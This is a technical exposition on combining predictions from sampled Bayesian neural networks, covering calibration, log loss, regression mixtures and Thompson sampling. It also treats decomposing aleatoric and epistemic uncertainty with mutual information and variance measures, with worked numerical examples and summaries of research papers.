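In the example, averaging gives B, the predicted class, a probability of 0.64. This figure depends on the weight distribution q(w), so it matches the real chance that B is correct only if q(w) describes the situation well.

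Finally, even if every network is calibrated, so that events to which it gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time, the average of their outputs may not be calibrated. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), in the two-class case the average can be calibrated only if the true frequency depends on the individual outputs through their average alone.

Even when that condition holds, the average can be wrong. Suppose two medical tests each come out positive for half of all patients, independently of each other. Patients with two positive results always have the disease, those with none never have it, and those with one have it half the time. One network uses only the first test, and another uses only the second. Each should output 0.75 for a positive result and 0.25 for a negative one, which match the true frequencies of disease given that result. For a patient with two positive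 results, the networks' average is 0.75, but the true frequency is 1.

When the averaged prediction is miscalibrated, it is usually underconfident. Each network's top probability is at least as large as the probability it gives to any other class, so the highest averaged probability cannot exceed the mean of the networks' top probabilities. Averaging therefore lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. This helps if the networks are overconfident, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that it typically harms calibration if they are already calibrated or underconfident. The paper reports this effect for separately trained networks, SWAG and dropout, with the SWAG and dropout averages more underconfident than single models. Engineers can correct much of the error by rescaling the averaged prediction, with the scale fitted on held-out data.

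### The network at the mean weights

An alternative that takes less computation is to set every weight to its mean μ and run that one network. Its output generally differs from the average output over q(w) because the softmax is nonlinear.

As an example, a classifier with a single weight w gives the positive class the probability sigmoid(wx), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the learned Gaussian for w has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The table below shows the probabilities the rules give with many draws, and its last column shows the share of networks that rank the positive class first.

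| x | Mean weight | Soft vote | Hard vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

At x = 4, a draw one standard deviation above the mean (w = 2) raises the output by only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat there. A draw one standard deviation below the mean (w = 0) lowers it by 0.48, to 0.5. Low draws therefore pull the average down much more than high draws raise it.

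As x grows, networks with a positive w output almost 1 and those with a negative w output almost 0. The soft vote therefore approaches the hard vote, which is the share of draws with w > 0, or 0.84. Logit averaging does not approach this value. Each logit is wx, so the average logit is x times the mean weight, and the prediction is the same as that of a single network with the mean weight. In this model, logit averaging removes the whole effect of the uncertainty in w.

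The soft vote also has a defect here. An input of x = 1,000,000 may be unlike anything in the training data, and a cautious prediction would be 0.5, but the average stays at 0.84 however large x gets. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this behaviour in two-class networks that use the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the logit has an approximately Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v, the average is close to

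sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

In the one-weight classifier, m is x and v is x², so the formula gives 0.70 at x = 1, 0.81 at x = 4 and approaches 0.83 as x grows without bound, all within 0.01 of the exact averages. For a given m, a larger v moves the result towards 0.5 but never past it, so under this approximation the average picks the same class as the mean-weight network and differs only in confidence.

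An ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves far from the data in almost any direction. The paper proves, under the same approximation, that Gaussian weights, even in the last layer alone, keep confidence below a limit. This limit depends on the fitted mean and covariance of the weights. In the one-weight example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 10 would lower the limit from 0.84 to 0.54.

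Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why the limit isn't 0.5. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. They add a random function whose variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance. Far from the data, confidence then falls to one divided by the number of classes. The method also works on a network that is already trained.

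In large networks, using the mean weights instead of averaging over sampled weights mainly worsens the predicted probabilities. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers with IVON, an optimiser that learns an independent Gaussian for each weight with nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary training. They compared the network at the mean weights with the average of 64 draws. Log loss scores the predicted probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, averaged over the test examples, so lower is better.

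| Data and network | Accuracy, mean weights | Accuracy, 64 draws | Log loss, mean weights | Log loss, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.30% | 77.46% | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.41% | 62.68% | 1.776 | 1.528 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 60.85% | 61.25% | 1.584 | 1.550 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.51% | 75.14% | 1.284 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 75.23% | 75.81% | 1.149 | 0.884 |

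Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and log loss fell by 2% to 29%. In the fourth row, a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had a log loss of 1.083, better than the mean-weight network's 1.284. Learning a weight distribution and then running only the means can therefore give worse probabilities than ordinary training.

### Log loss and accuracy of the average

The soft vote's log loss is never higher than the mean log loss of the networks that go into it. This holds for every input and every true label, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p_s be the probability that network s gives to the true label, and p̄ the average of these. The logarithm curves downwards, so it lies below its tangent at p̄:

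log p_s ≤ log p̄ + (p_s − p̄) / p̄

Averaging both sides over the networks makes the last term zero, since the differences p_s − p̄ cancel out. That leaves

(1/S) Σ_s log p_s ≤ log p̄

and changing the signs gives the result for log loss. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, which makes the same statement for any convex loss, that is, any loss whose curve bends upwards. Squared error is another. There the gain is exactly the variance of the networks' outputs, so averaging helps most when the networks differ most.

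In the three-network example, if A is the true class, the networks' log losses are 0.67, 0.67 and 3.00. Their mean is 1.45, and the soft vote's loss is 1.03. If B is true, the mean is 0.49 and the soft vote's loss is 0.44. The soft vote's loss is lower than the mean in both cases. When A is true, the first two networks each have a lower loss than the soft vote, but nobody knows beforehand which networks those will be.

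Razafindralambo and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the logit average and for a family of rules between it and the soft vote, so the theorem does not favor the soft vote. In the logit average, the geometric means add up to at most one, so rescaling them to total one can only raise the probability of the true label. In the example they add up to 0.846, so the loss is lower than the networks' mean loss by −log 0.846 = 0.17 whichever class is true: 1.28 instead of 1.45 for A, and 0.33 instead of 0.49 for B. The logit average has a lower loss than the soft vote if B is true and a higher one if A is true.

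Experiments don't settle the choice either. The family consists of averages of the form ((1/S) Σ_s p_s^r)^(1/r), rescaled to sum to one, where r = 1 gives the soft vote and r = 0 the logit average. Razafindralambo and colleagues tested it on groups of ten separately trained networks. Every r between 0 and 1 gave a lower log loss than single networks on all three datasets, but the best r was about 1.4 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), between 0.3 and 0.5 for a set of skin images dominated by one class, and between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews.

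*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the rules' accuracy on CREMA-D, an audio-video dataset of emotional speech. Logit averaging was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging, the soft vote, was the least accurate, and calibrating each model first closed part of the gap. These ensembles mix models trained on different kinds of input, whose confidence may be on different scales. Networks drawn from a single q(w) share one architecture and one training run, so this result is only weak evidence about them. The argument for using the soft vote with sampled networks is that it estimates the predictive distribution. An engineer who cares only about a test score can try both rules on held-out data.

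Accuracy has no guarantee like the one for log loss, because it counts each prediction as right or wrong, and such a count is not a convex loss. If A is the true class in the three-network example, two of the three networks are right, for a mean accuracy of 67%, but the soft vote picks B and scores zero. Hard voting can also do worse than the average network. If three networks are each right on a different one of three inputs, their mean accuracy is 33%, but the majority is wrong every time. If each network is instead wrong on a different one of the three inputs, the mean is 67% and the majority is right every time.

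Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that averaging more networks can affect log loss and accuracy differently. They trained a small network with dropout to tell melanomas from a harmless kind of skin lesion, then averaged the predictions of more and more dropout networks. Log loss fell steadily, but overall accuracy followed no clear pattern because it combined two opposite trends. Accuracy rose on images where the average over infinitely many networks gave the right answer and fell on images where it gave the wrong one. Adding networks brings the averaged prediction closer to the one that q(w) implies, so when that prediction is wrong, the average becomes more likely to be wrong too.

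### Mixtures in regression

In regression, each sampled network outputs a Gaussian with its own mean m_s and noise level n_s. Averaging these distributions, as the predictive integral requires, gives a mixture:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s N(y; m_s, n_s²)

Its mean and variance are

m̄ = (1/S) Σ_s m_s

v = (1/S) Σ_s n_s² + (1/S) Σ_s (m_s − m̄)²

The first part of v is the average noise, and the second comes from differences between the networks. Jospin and colleagues summarise a regression output by the average and covariance of the sampled outputs. If those outputs are the networks' means, the covariance contains only the second part, so an interval built from it will be too narrow for real measurements, which include the noise.

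A mixture of Gaussians can be skewed, have heavy tails or have several peaks, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for combining predictions. A mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation has two peaks if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

Suppose a driving system predicts how far a cyclist will move sideways at a junction. Half of the networks predict 3 metres to the left and half predict 3 metres to the right, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 metre. The combined prediction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so "0 metres, give or take 3.2" is a correct summary. However, a Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a 25% chance that the cyclist will move less than 1 metre to either side, while the mixture gives a 2% chance.

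The regression version of logit averaging would make the error much worse. Multiplying the two Gaussians, taking the square root and rescaling gives a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 metre. It puts 68% of the probability in the strip where the networks put almost none.

The mean is still the best single prediction if errors are penalized by their square. For other purposes, a program can sample from the mixture by picking one of the networks at random, drawing a value from that network's Gaussian, and repeating this a few thousand times. A histogram of the values shows any separate peaks, and the percentiles of the values give intervals that don't assume a bell shape.

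### Networks in the minority

Averaging discards information, and Manchingal (2025) objects in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that it can suppress a minority of networks that had the right answer. Manchingal illustrates this with two photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 100 sampled predictions for each photograph. For a photograph of an airplane, most networks gave "automobile" a high probability, one gave "airplane" about 0.34, and the average picked "automobile". For a photograph of an automobile, more networks ranked "truck" first than any other class, with "automobile" close behind, and the average picked "truck".

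The first photograph is weak evidence against averaging. The one network stands out only because the true label is known, and a rule that followed such outliers would also follow them on the many images where they are wrong. The second is stronger evidence, because a large share of the networks supported the correct class and a user who saw only the word "truck" would not know it. But much of that information is lost because only the winning class is reported. The averaged probabilities would still show "automobile" as a serious alternative.

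*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar et al., 2025) replaces the average with a set of predictions. For each group of classes, the method takes the lowest probability that any sampled network gives it. The prediction is the set of all distributions that give every group at least its lowest probability, called a credal set. In the three-network example, the probability of class A ranges from 0.05 to 0.51. A set containing every distribution would always include the truth, so the paper's score adds a penalty for the size of the set, multiplied by a factor that the user chooses. For a single distribution, the penalty is zero and the score is an ordinary distance from the true label.

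The range keeps the disagreement that an average removes, but it depends on the most extreme draws. Adding networks can only widen it, so two engineers who use the same q(w) but different values of S would report different ranges. In the one-weight classifier at x = 4, the range approaches 0 to 1 as S grows, while the soft vote converges to 0.82.

A simpler remedy is to keep the average as the prediction and use the networks' disagreement to decide whether to trust it. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that answer questions about images by choosing among 3,129 possible answers. The system picks the answer with the highest average probability and computes its confidence as that average minus the standard deviation of the probabilities the sampled networks gave it. If the confidence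 is below a threshold, the system declines to answer.

Suppose five networks each give an answer a score of 0.80. The standard deviation is zero and the confidence is 0.80. If four give 0.95 and one gives 0.20, the average is still 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.34 and the confidence drops to 0.46. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would accept the answer in the first case and withhold the same answer in the second.

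Wieczorek and colleagues report that this selector consistently improved results in the setting where errors have the worst consequences. It brought no systematic benefit when the draws came from dropout, and they suggest this may be because dropout doesn't learn its distribution. The lowered figure is also not a probability, because subtracting the standard deviation makes it systematically too low, so they use the plain average whenever they measure calibration.

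### A single draw for choosing actions

A program that must act and learn from the results can do better with one sampled network than with the average. The standard method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. At each step the program draws one weight instantiation from q(w) and takes the action with the highest expected reward in the current situation according to that network. It then observes the reward, updates q(w) and makes a new draw. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the program takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. That probability is the action's share of hard votes under q(w), so Thompson sampling amounts to picking one network at random and following its vote.

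Blundell and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which a program receives a list of each mushroom's features and chooses whether to eat it. An edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. A poisonous one gives −35 half of the time and 5 otherwise, an average of −15. Not eating gives 0, and the program isn't shown the reward eating would have given. The average reward for eating is positive only if the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 0.75.

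Suppose 30% of the networks under q(w) give a probability of 0.9 that a mushroom is edible, and the rest give 0.4. The average is 0.55, which makes the expected reward of eating −4. A program that follows the average leaves the mushroom, learns nothing and makes the same choice next time. Under Thompson sampling, it eats the mushroom 30% of the time, and the results soon show which group of networks is closer to the truth. As q(w) narrows, the sampled networks agree more often and the program stops experimenting.

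Each agent used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict the reward of an action. Blundell and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with a player who knows which mushrooms are edible, and averaged it over five runs. An agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward did not start eating mushrooms until about step 1,000. Another that acted at random 5% of the time kept exploring too much. The Bayes by Backprop agent both ate and declined mushrooms from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

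That agent didn't follow Thompson sampling strictly, because it averaged the outputs of two weight draws before each choice, which reduces exploration. In the example above, a mixed pair of draws averages 0.65, so the program eats only if both draws give 0.9. That happens 9% of the time, compared with 30% for a single draw. With many draws, the program would almost never eat.

Thompson sampling also depends more directly on the width of q(w) than prediction does. If the distribution is too narrow, the program settles on a poor action early, and if it is too wide, the program keeps experimenting after the answer is clear. Later tests suggest that the settings matter a lot. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018) compared many methods on the same mushroom task by simple regret, the loss remaining at the end of learning. Four configurations of Bayes by Backprop scored between 0.35 and 1.13,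 while three configurations of bootstrapped networks (separate networks trained on resampled data) scored between 0.22 and 0.51.

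## What the spread of the outputs measures

An averaged prediction doesn't show whether the sampled networks agreed, so the standard scores divide its total uncertainty into the uncertainty within individual networks and the uncertainty from differences between them. People usually interpret these parts as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. The division is exact, but this interpretation depends on conditions that often fail.

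### The variance split in regression

The variance of a regression mixture, the average noise plus the variance of the networks' means, is a case of the law of total variance. For a numerical outcome y and all the networks under q(w), the law is

Var(y) = E_q[Var(y | w)] + Var_q(E[y | w])

The proof splits the distance between an outcome and the overall mean into two steps, from the outcome to its own network's mean and from there to the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because each network's outcomes are centred on that network's mean.

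Suppose five sampled networks predict that a parcel will arrive in 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6 days, each with a noise variance of 0.25. Their mean is 2.0, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.40. Dividing by 5 gives 0.08, the variance among these five networks. Dividing by 4 gives 0.10, the usual estimate of the variance under q(w), because a small sample lies closer to its own mean than to the mean of the whole distribution. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 0.35, or a standard deviation of 0.59 days, compared with 0.50 from the noise alone.

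More records of similar deliveries would usually reduce the 0.10, but the 0.25 would remain unless the model got better inputs. If engineers added the weather forecast as an input, part of the 0.25 would become predictable, even though the deliveries had not changed. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods and scores, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) make the general point that whether a variation counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen model and its inputs.

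The variance split also misses disagreement about the noise. If two networks both predict 2.0 days, one with a noise variance of 0.05 and the other with 0.45, the average noise variance is 0.25 and the variance of the means is zero. The figures would be the same if both networks gave a noise variance of 0.25.

### Scores for a classifier

The simplest score is the winning class's share of the hard votes, but it reflects only disagreement about which class ranks first. A finer score is the variance of each class's probability across the networks, (1/S) Σ_s (p_s − p̄)². Its square root, the standard deviation, is on the same scale as the probabilities.

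The most common score divides the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s) + MI

Here p_s is the full set of class probabilities from network s, and p̄ is their average. The mean entropy of the single networks stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. In information theory, mutual information is the average amount that learning one quantity reveals about another, and here the two quantities are the outcome and the choice of network. It also equals the average KL divergence of the networks from their mean:

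MI = (1/S) Σ_s KL[p_s || p̄]

It is therefore zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities.

The table below applies the scores to three scans, each run through four sampled networks. Entropies are in bits.

| Probability of "malignant" | Average | Standard deviation | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
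| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The first two scans have the same average prediction and the same total entropy. In the scan where every network outputs 0.50, a doctor would need a different test, such as a biopsy. In the other, the networks split evenly between outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, so they give opposite answers with near certainty. For the scan with an average of 0.90, nearly all of the 0.47 bits of total entropy would remain even if someone could identify the right network.

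With S sampled networks, mutual information can't exceed log₂ S bits, because identifying one of S networks takes at most that much information. Two networks therefore give at most 1 bit, even with ten classes, where the total entropy can be 3.3 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that many combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible for a finite set of networks. In particular, when the averaged prediction is confident, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part.

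A low epistemic share for a confident prediction may reflect only a small number of sampled networks, S. For the scan with an average output of 0.90, four networks disagree most if three output 1 and the fourth outputs 0.6. The mean entropy is then 0.24 bits and the mutual information 0.23 bits. Ten networks can have the same average with nine outputs of 1 and one of 0, which makes the whole 0.47 bits epistemic. This limit is separate from the score's tendency to come out too low on average when S is small.

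### Which differences count most

When the networks differ only a little, mutual information is close to a weighted sum of variances. In nats,

MI ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k) / p̄_k

and with two classes this becomes Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)). For the scan with an average of 0.90, the variance is 0.00125, so the formula gives 0.0069 nats, or 0.0100 bits, where the exact value is 0.0104. It fails for large differences. For the scan on which the networks split, it gives 0.69 bits instead of 0.92.

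Dividing by p̄_k makes the same variance count more for an improbable class. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces this to the curvature of entropy, which is 100 at a probability of 0.01 and 2 at 0.5. If the four outputs were 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, their variance would still be 0.00125, but the mutual information would be only 0.0036 bits, about a third of its value for outputs around 0.90.

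Log loss treats errors in the same way. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.02, forecasting 0.01 instead adds 0.0039 nats to the average loss. If the true probability is 0.51, forecasting 0.50 adds only 0.0002 nats, about a twentieth as much, although both forecasts are off by 0.01.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a version of the formula for large training sets. The variance of the predictions, and therefore the mutual information, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They see the weighting as an advantage because it makes mutual information high when the networks' predictions vary but the true outcome is nearly certain, which is when more data should resolve the disagreement. Their proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the truth and that the data identify it.

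Networks that spread their probability over several classes can disagree noticeably without raising the mutual information much. Suppose one network gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. They rank different classes first, but the mutual information is only 0.07 bits out of a possible 1. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative, the mean KL divergence over all pairs of networks, which compares the networks with each other instead of with their average. It is more sensitive, giving 3.2 bits on the scan that splits the networks, against 0.92 for mutual information. However, it has no upper limit, and one network that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the result. A third score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is bounded but less sensitive. The survey doesn't name a best score, because the choice depends on the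 networks and the data.

### Mutual information and ignorance

Mutual information works as a measure of disagreement, but researchers dispute whether it measures ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that any measure of the three uncertainties should have. They state them for the distribution of the class probabilities p, which here means the outputs of all the networks under q(w):

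- None of the three uncertainties is negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the distribution puts all its weight on a single p.
- Total and epistemic uncertainty are largest if the distribution is uniform, which stands for complete ignorance.
- Spreading the distribution more widely around the same mean never lowers total or epistemic uncertainty. A strict version requires that it raises both.
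- Moving the distribution towards equal class probabilities, without changing its shape, never lowers total or aleatoric uncertainty.
- Moving the distribution in any direction, without changing its shape, leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

The entropy measures lack several properties that measures of uncertainty should have. Suppose there are two classes and the probability p of one of them is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over all values of p, 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. Complete ignorance about p therefore appears as mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the networks output 0 and the other half output 1, even though someone in that state knows that the outcome is not random. Wimmer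 and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

It also fails the last requirement, as the outputs around 0.50 and 0.90 showed. The total entropy fails the strict version of the spreading rule because it depends only on the average. It is 1 bit for the uniform distribution, for the split between 0 and 1, and for a model that is sure the probability is 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fall when the distribution spreads out, but this claim doesn't hold. Their example compares a distribution with a mean of 0.70 to one with a mean of 0.50. If the mean stays the same, so does the total entropy. The average entropy of the networks can only fall, because entropy is concave, so mutual information rises.

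A separate problem is that the aleatoric part depends on the uncertainty about p. Under the uniform distribution, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 bits, if p is 0 or 1, to 1 bit, if p is 0.5. The 0.72 is an average over the possible values of p, so it changes as the distribution over p changes. Treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts is also questionable. At the start of learning, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum of 1 bit, which leaves nothing for the aleatoric part even if the outcomes are noisy. Wimmer and colleagues infer that subtracting such an ideal epistemic measure from the total would give at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

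Researchers tested estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using either ten separately trained networks or ten draws from a Laplace approximation. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the images, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of the four cases, although the images' real ambiguity stayed the same. Shrinking the images to 3 × 3 pixels raised the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed, except with the Laplace approximation on the digits.

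The sampling method also changed the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes increasingly close to a square. They expected the aleatoric part to rise as the shapes became more ambiguous, and separately trained networks roughly matched this. The Laplace approximation instead put most of the uncertainty in the epistemic part and left the aleatoric part almost unchanged.

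A defender of mutual information can accept the 0.28 bits and reject the requirement it violates. Under a uniform distribution, every p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Someone who believes this and later learns p exactly will, on average, still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so 0.28 bits is the correct expected reduction. On this view, the uniform distribution is a poor description of knowing nothing. Wimmer and colleagues raise the same doubt themselves, arguing that a single distribution can't distinguish someone who has no idea what p is from someone who knows that all its values are equally common.

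### Variance for each class

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law of total variance to each class separately. They treat "the label is class k" as an outcome that is either 1 or 0. If p_k is a network's probability for the class, then

p̄_k(1 − p̄_k) = E_q[p_k(1 − p_k)] + Var_q(p_k)

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the outputs is the epistemic part. For the scan with an average of 0.90, this is 0.09 = 0.08875 + 0.00125. For the scan on which the networks disagree, it is 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24. Summing these values over the classes gives a score for the whole prediction.

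Sale and colleagues prove that shifting the distribution doesn't change this epistemic part, a requirement that mutual information fails. Some objections still apply to the variance measures, though. Under the uniform distribution, the epistemic part is 0.083 out of a total of 0.25, and it is still largest when the distribution is split between 0 and 1. The total, p̄(1 − p̄), also depends only on the average.

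Both families of measures define uncertainty in terms of expected loss, but they use different loss functions. Sale and colleagues define total uncertainty as the smallest expected loss that a forecaster who knows the distribution over p can achieve, and aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss of a forecaster who also knows p. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Log loss gives entropy and mutual information, and squared error gives the variances. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes more generally that the choice of measure should follow from the decision and its loss. Whether the same disagreement should count for more around 0.01 than around 0.50 then depends on whether errors on rare events matter more to the user.

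Separate uncertainty scores for each class can also show what data to collect. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans from patients with lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer and from people without tumours. For one patient with several tumours, uncertainty about melanoma was low, with almost no epistemic part, while both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were high for lung cancer and lymphoma. An expert could label more examples of those two diseases and skip melanoma. With only a single overall score, the expert would have had reason to label more examples of every class.

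The choice between variance and entropy measures made little difference for ranking whole predictions. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, discarded the test images with the highest total uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. The accuracy curves for the two kinds of measure were close together.

### How much uncertainty more data would remove

The strongest practical argument for mutual information comes from active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Total entropy is a poor guide because it can be as high for an image that nobody can classify as for one the model has not yet learned to classify. Mutual information has become a standard score for choosing which examples to label, under the name BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement).

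Two scans have an average prediction of 0.50. Suppose a doctor finds that the one on which the networks split is malignant. By Bayes' rule, the two networks that gave it 0.99 now have 99% of the probability between them. The averaged prediction for an identical scan rises to 0.98, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.14 bits. A label for the other scan, to which every network gave 0.50, changes nothing because all the networks gave either result the same probability.

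*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that mutual information is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, though many texts treat the two as the same. The removable uncertainty is today's entropy minus the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data. Because the future data are unknown, mutual information replaces them with the data the model expects, and it relies on the assumption that the model learns by Bayes' rule.

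Mutual information can be far from the actual reduction in entropy. For example, someone with a uniform distribution over a coin's probability of heads has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the next toss will still be 1 bit after many tosses, so the true reduction is zero. If the coin has two heads, the reduction is 1 bit, and if it lands heads 90% of the time, the reduction is 0.53 bits. The figure of 0.28 bits is right on average over all the coins the person considers possible, but wrong for nearly every individual coin.

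The paper measured the error in very simple models that allow exact Bayesian updating, with training sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. The error was large for small sets and disappeared as they grew. Earlier experiments with small training sets are consistent with this result. According to the paper, treating all the current entropy as removable would have been more accurate in those experiments than using mutual information.

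In the paper's active-learning experiments, mutual information was a better guide to what to label than total entropy, even if total entropy is the better estimate of how much uncertainty more data will remove. The proposed explanation is that mutual information also estimates how much the next single label will reveal about the weights, and estimates this more accurately. Active learning adds a few labels at a time, so this short-run quantity matters more. The paper doesn't claim that this holds in every setting, and it notes that scores aimed at the predictions of interest, instead of at the weights, can work better still.

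### Uncertainty that more of the same data leaves in place

Even a perfect estimate would not specify which data the model will receive. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions of inputs. In region A, labels are fair coin tosses. In region B, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region A, and the task is to predict a label in region B.

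The data from region A contain no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty in region B stays at 1 bit however much data from region A is added to the training set. All of this uncertainty counts as mutual information, because anyone who knew the bit would know the label. A single label from region B would remove it. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that disappears with more training data, therefore conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source removes and a part that only data from a different source removes.

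A similar problem arises when a classifier trained only on scans of adults is given a child's scan. A high score might lead its engineers to order another 10,000 scans of adults, which may not improve the model's predictions for children at all. Rare examples help only slowly, because if a fraction η of the training data comes from region B, the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If that fraction is one in 10,000, a training set much smaller than 10,000 is hardly better than one with no examples from B.

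New data can increase mutual information. Suppose a hidden setting and an outcome are independent fair bits. Knowing the setting doesn't help predict the outcome, so their mutual information is zero. A sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal. The outcome's total entropy is still 1 bit, but knowing the setting would now reveal the outcome. All of the uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic.

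The sampled networks may not show this uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version of the two-region problem, in which the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. The ensemble's estimate was 0.231 early in training and fell to 0.00035 by the end. The networks learned from many versions of the problem, with the hidden bit set to 0 in some and 1 in others, so the best single prediction for region B under log loss was 0.5, and every network converged to it. In a faithful sample, half of the networks would have predicted 0.1 and half 0.9.

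Young's analysis of linear models is relevant to Bayesian networks as well as separately trained ones. If a model has more weights than training examples, the data don't determine the weights along some directions. The exact posterior is as wide as the prior along those directions, so doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles the spread they cause in the predictions. In an ensemble trained by gradient descent from random weights, the width along those directions is instead that of the starting values. In both cases, the spread of predictions for an input that the data don't constrain reflects a setting that an engineer chose before training.

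### Different weights that compute the same function

In Young's example, the data do not determine the function. Data can also determine the function without determining the weights, and *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this case for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

The simplest reason different weights can give the same output is that the order of the hidden units in a layer doesn't matter. Swapping two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the output. A layer of M units has M! such orderings, which is 120 for five units and about 3.6 million for ten.

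A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit's output among several units. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 outputs 4x for positive x. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to about 1.73. They output x and 3x, which add up to 4x. The squared weights sum to 8 in both versions, so a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives them the same density. The first unit can produce any share c of the output if the original weights are multiplied by √c for that unit and by √(1 − c) for the other. Since c can have any value between 0 and 1, the equivalent settings form a continuous curve, and no amount of data can distinguish between them.

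Rügamer tested the theory on data generated by a known network with five hidden units, using 64 to 16,384 examples and sampling the weights with a Markov chain method. When the model was the same size as that network, its average prediction converged to the truth as the data grew. The variance of the weights disappeared within a single arrangement but stayed constant across the different arrangements. In larger models, the shares c varied between draws as the theory predicts.

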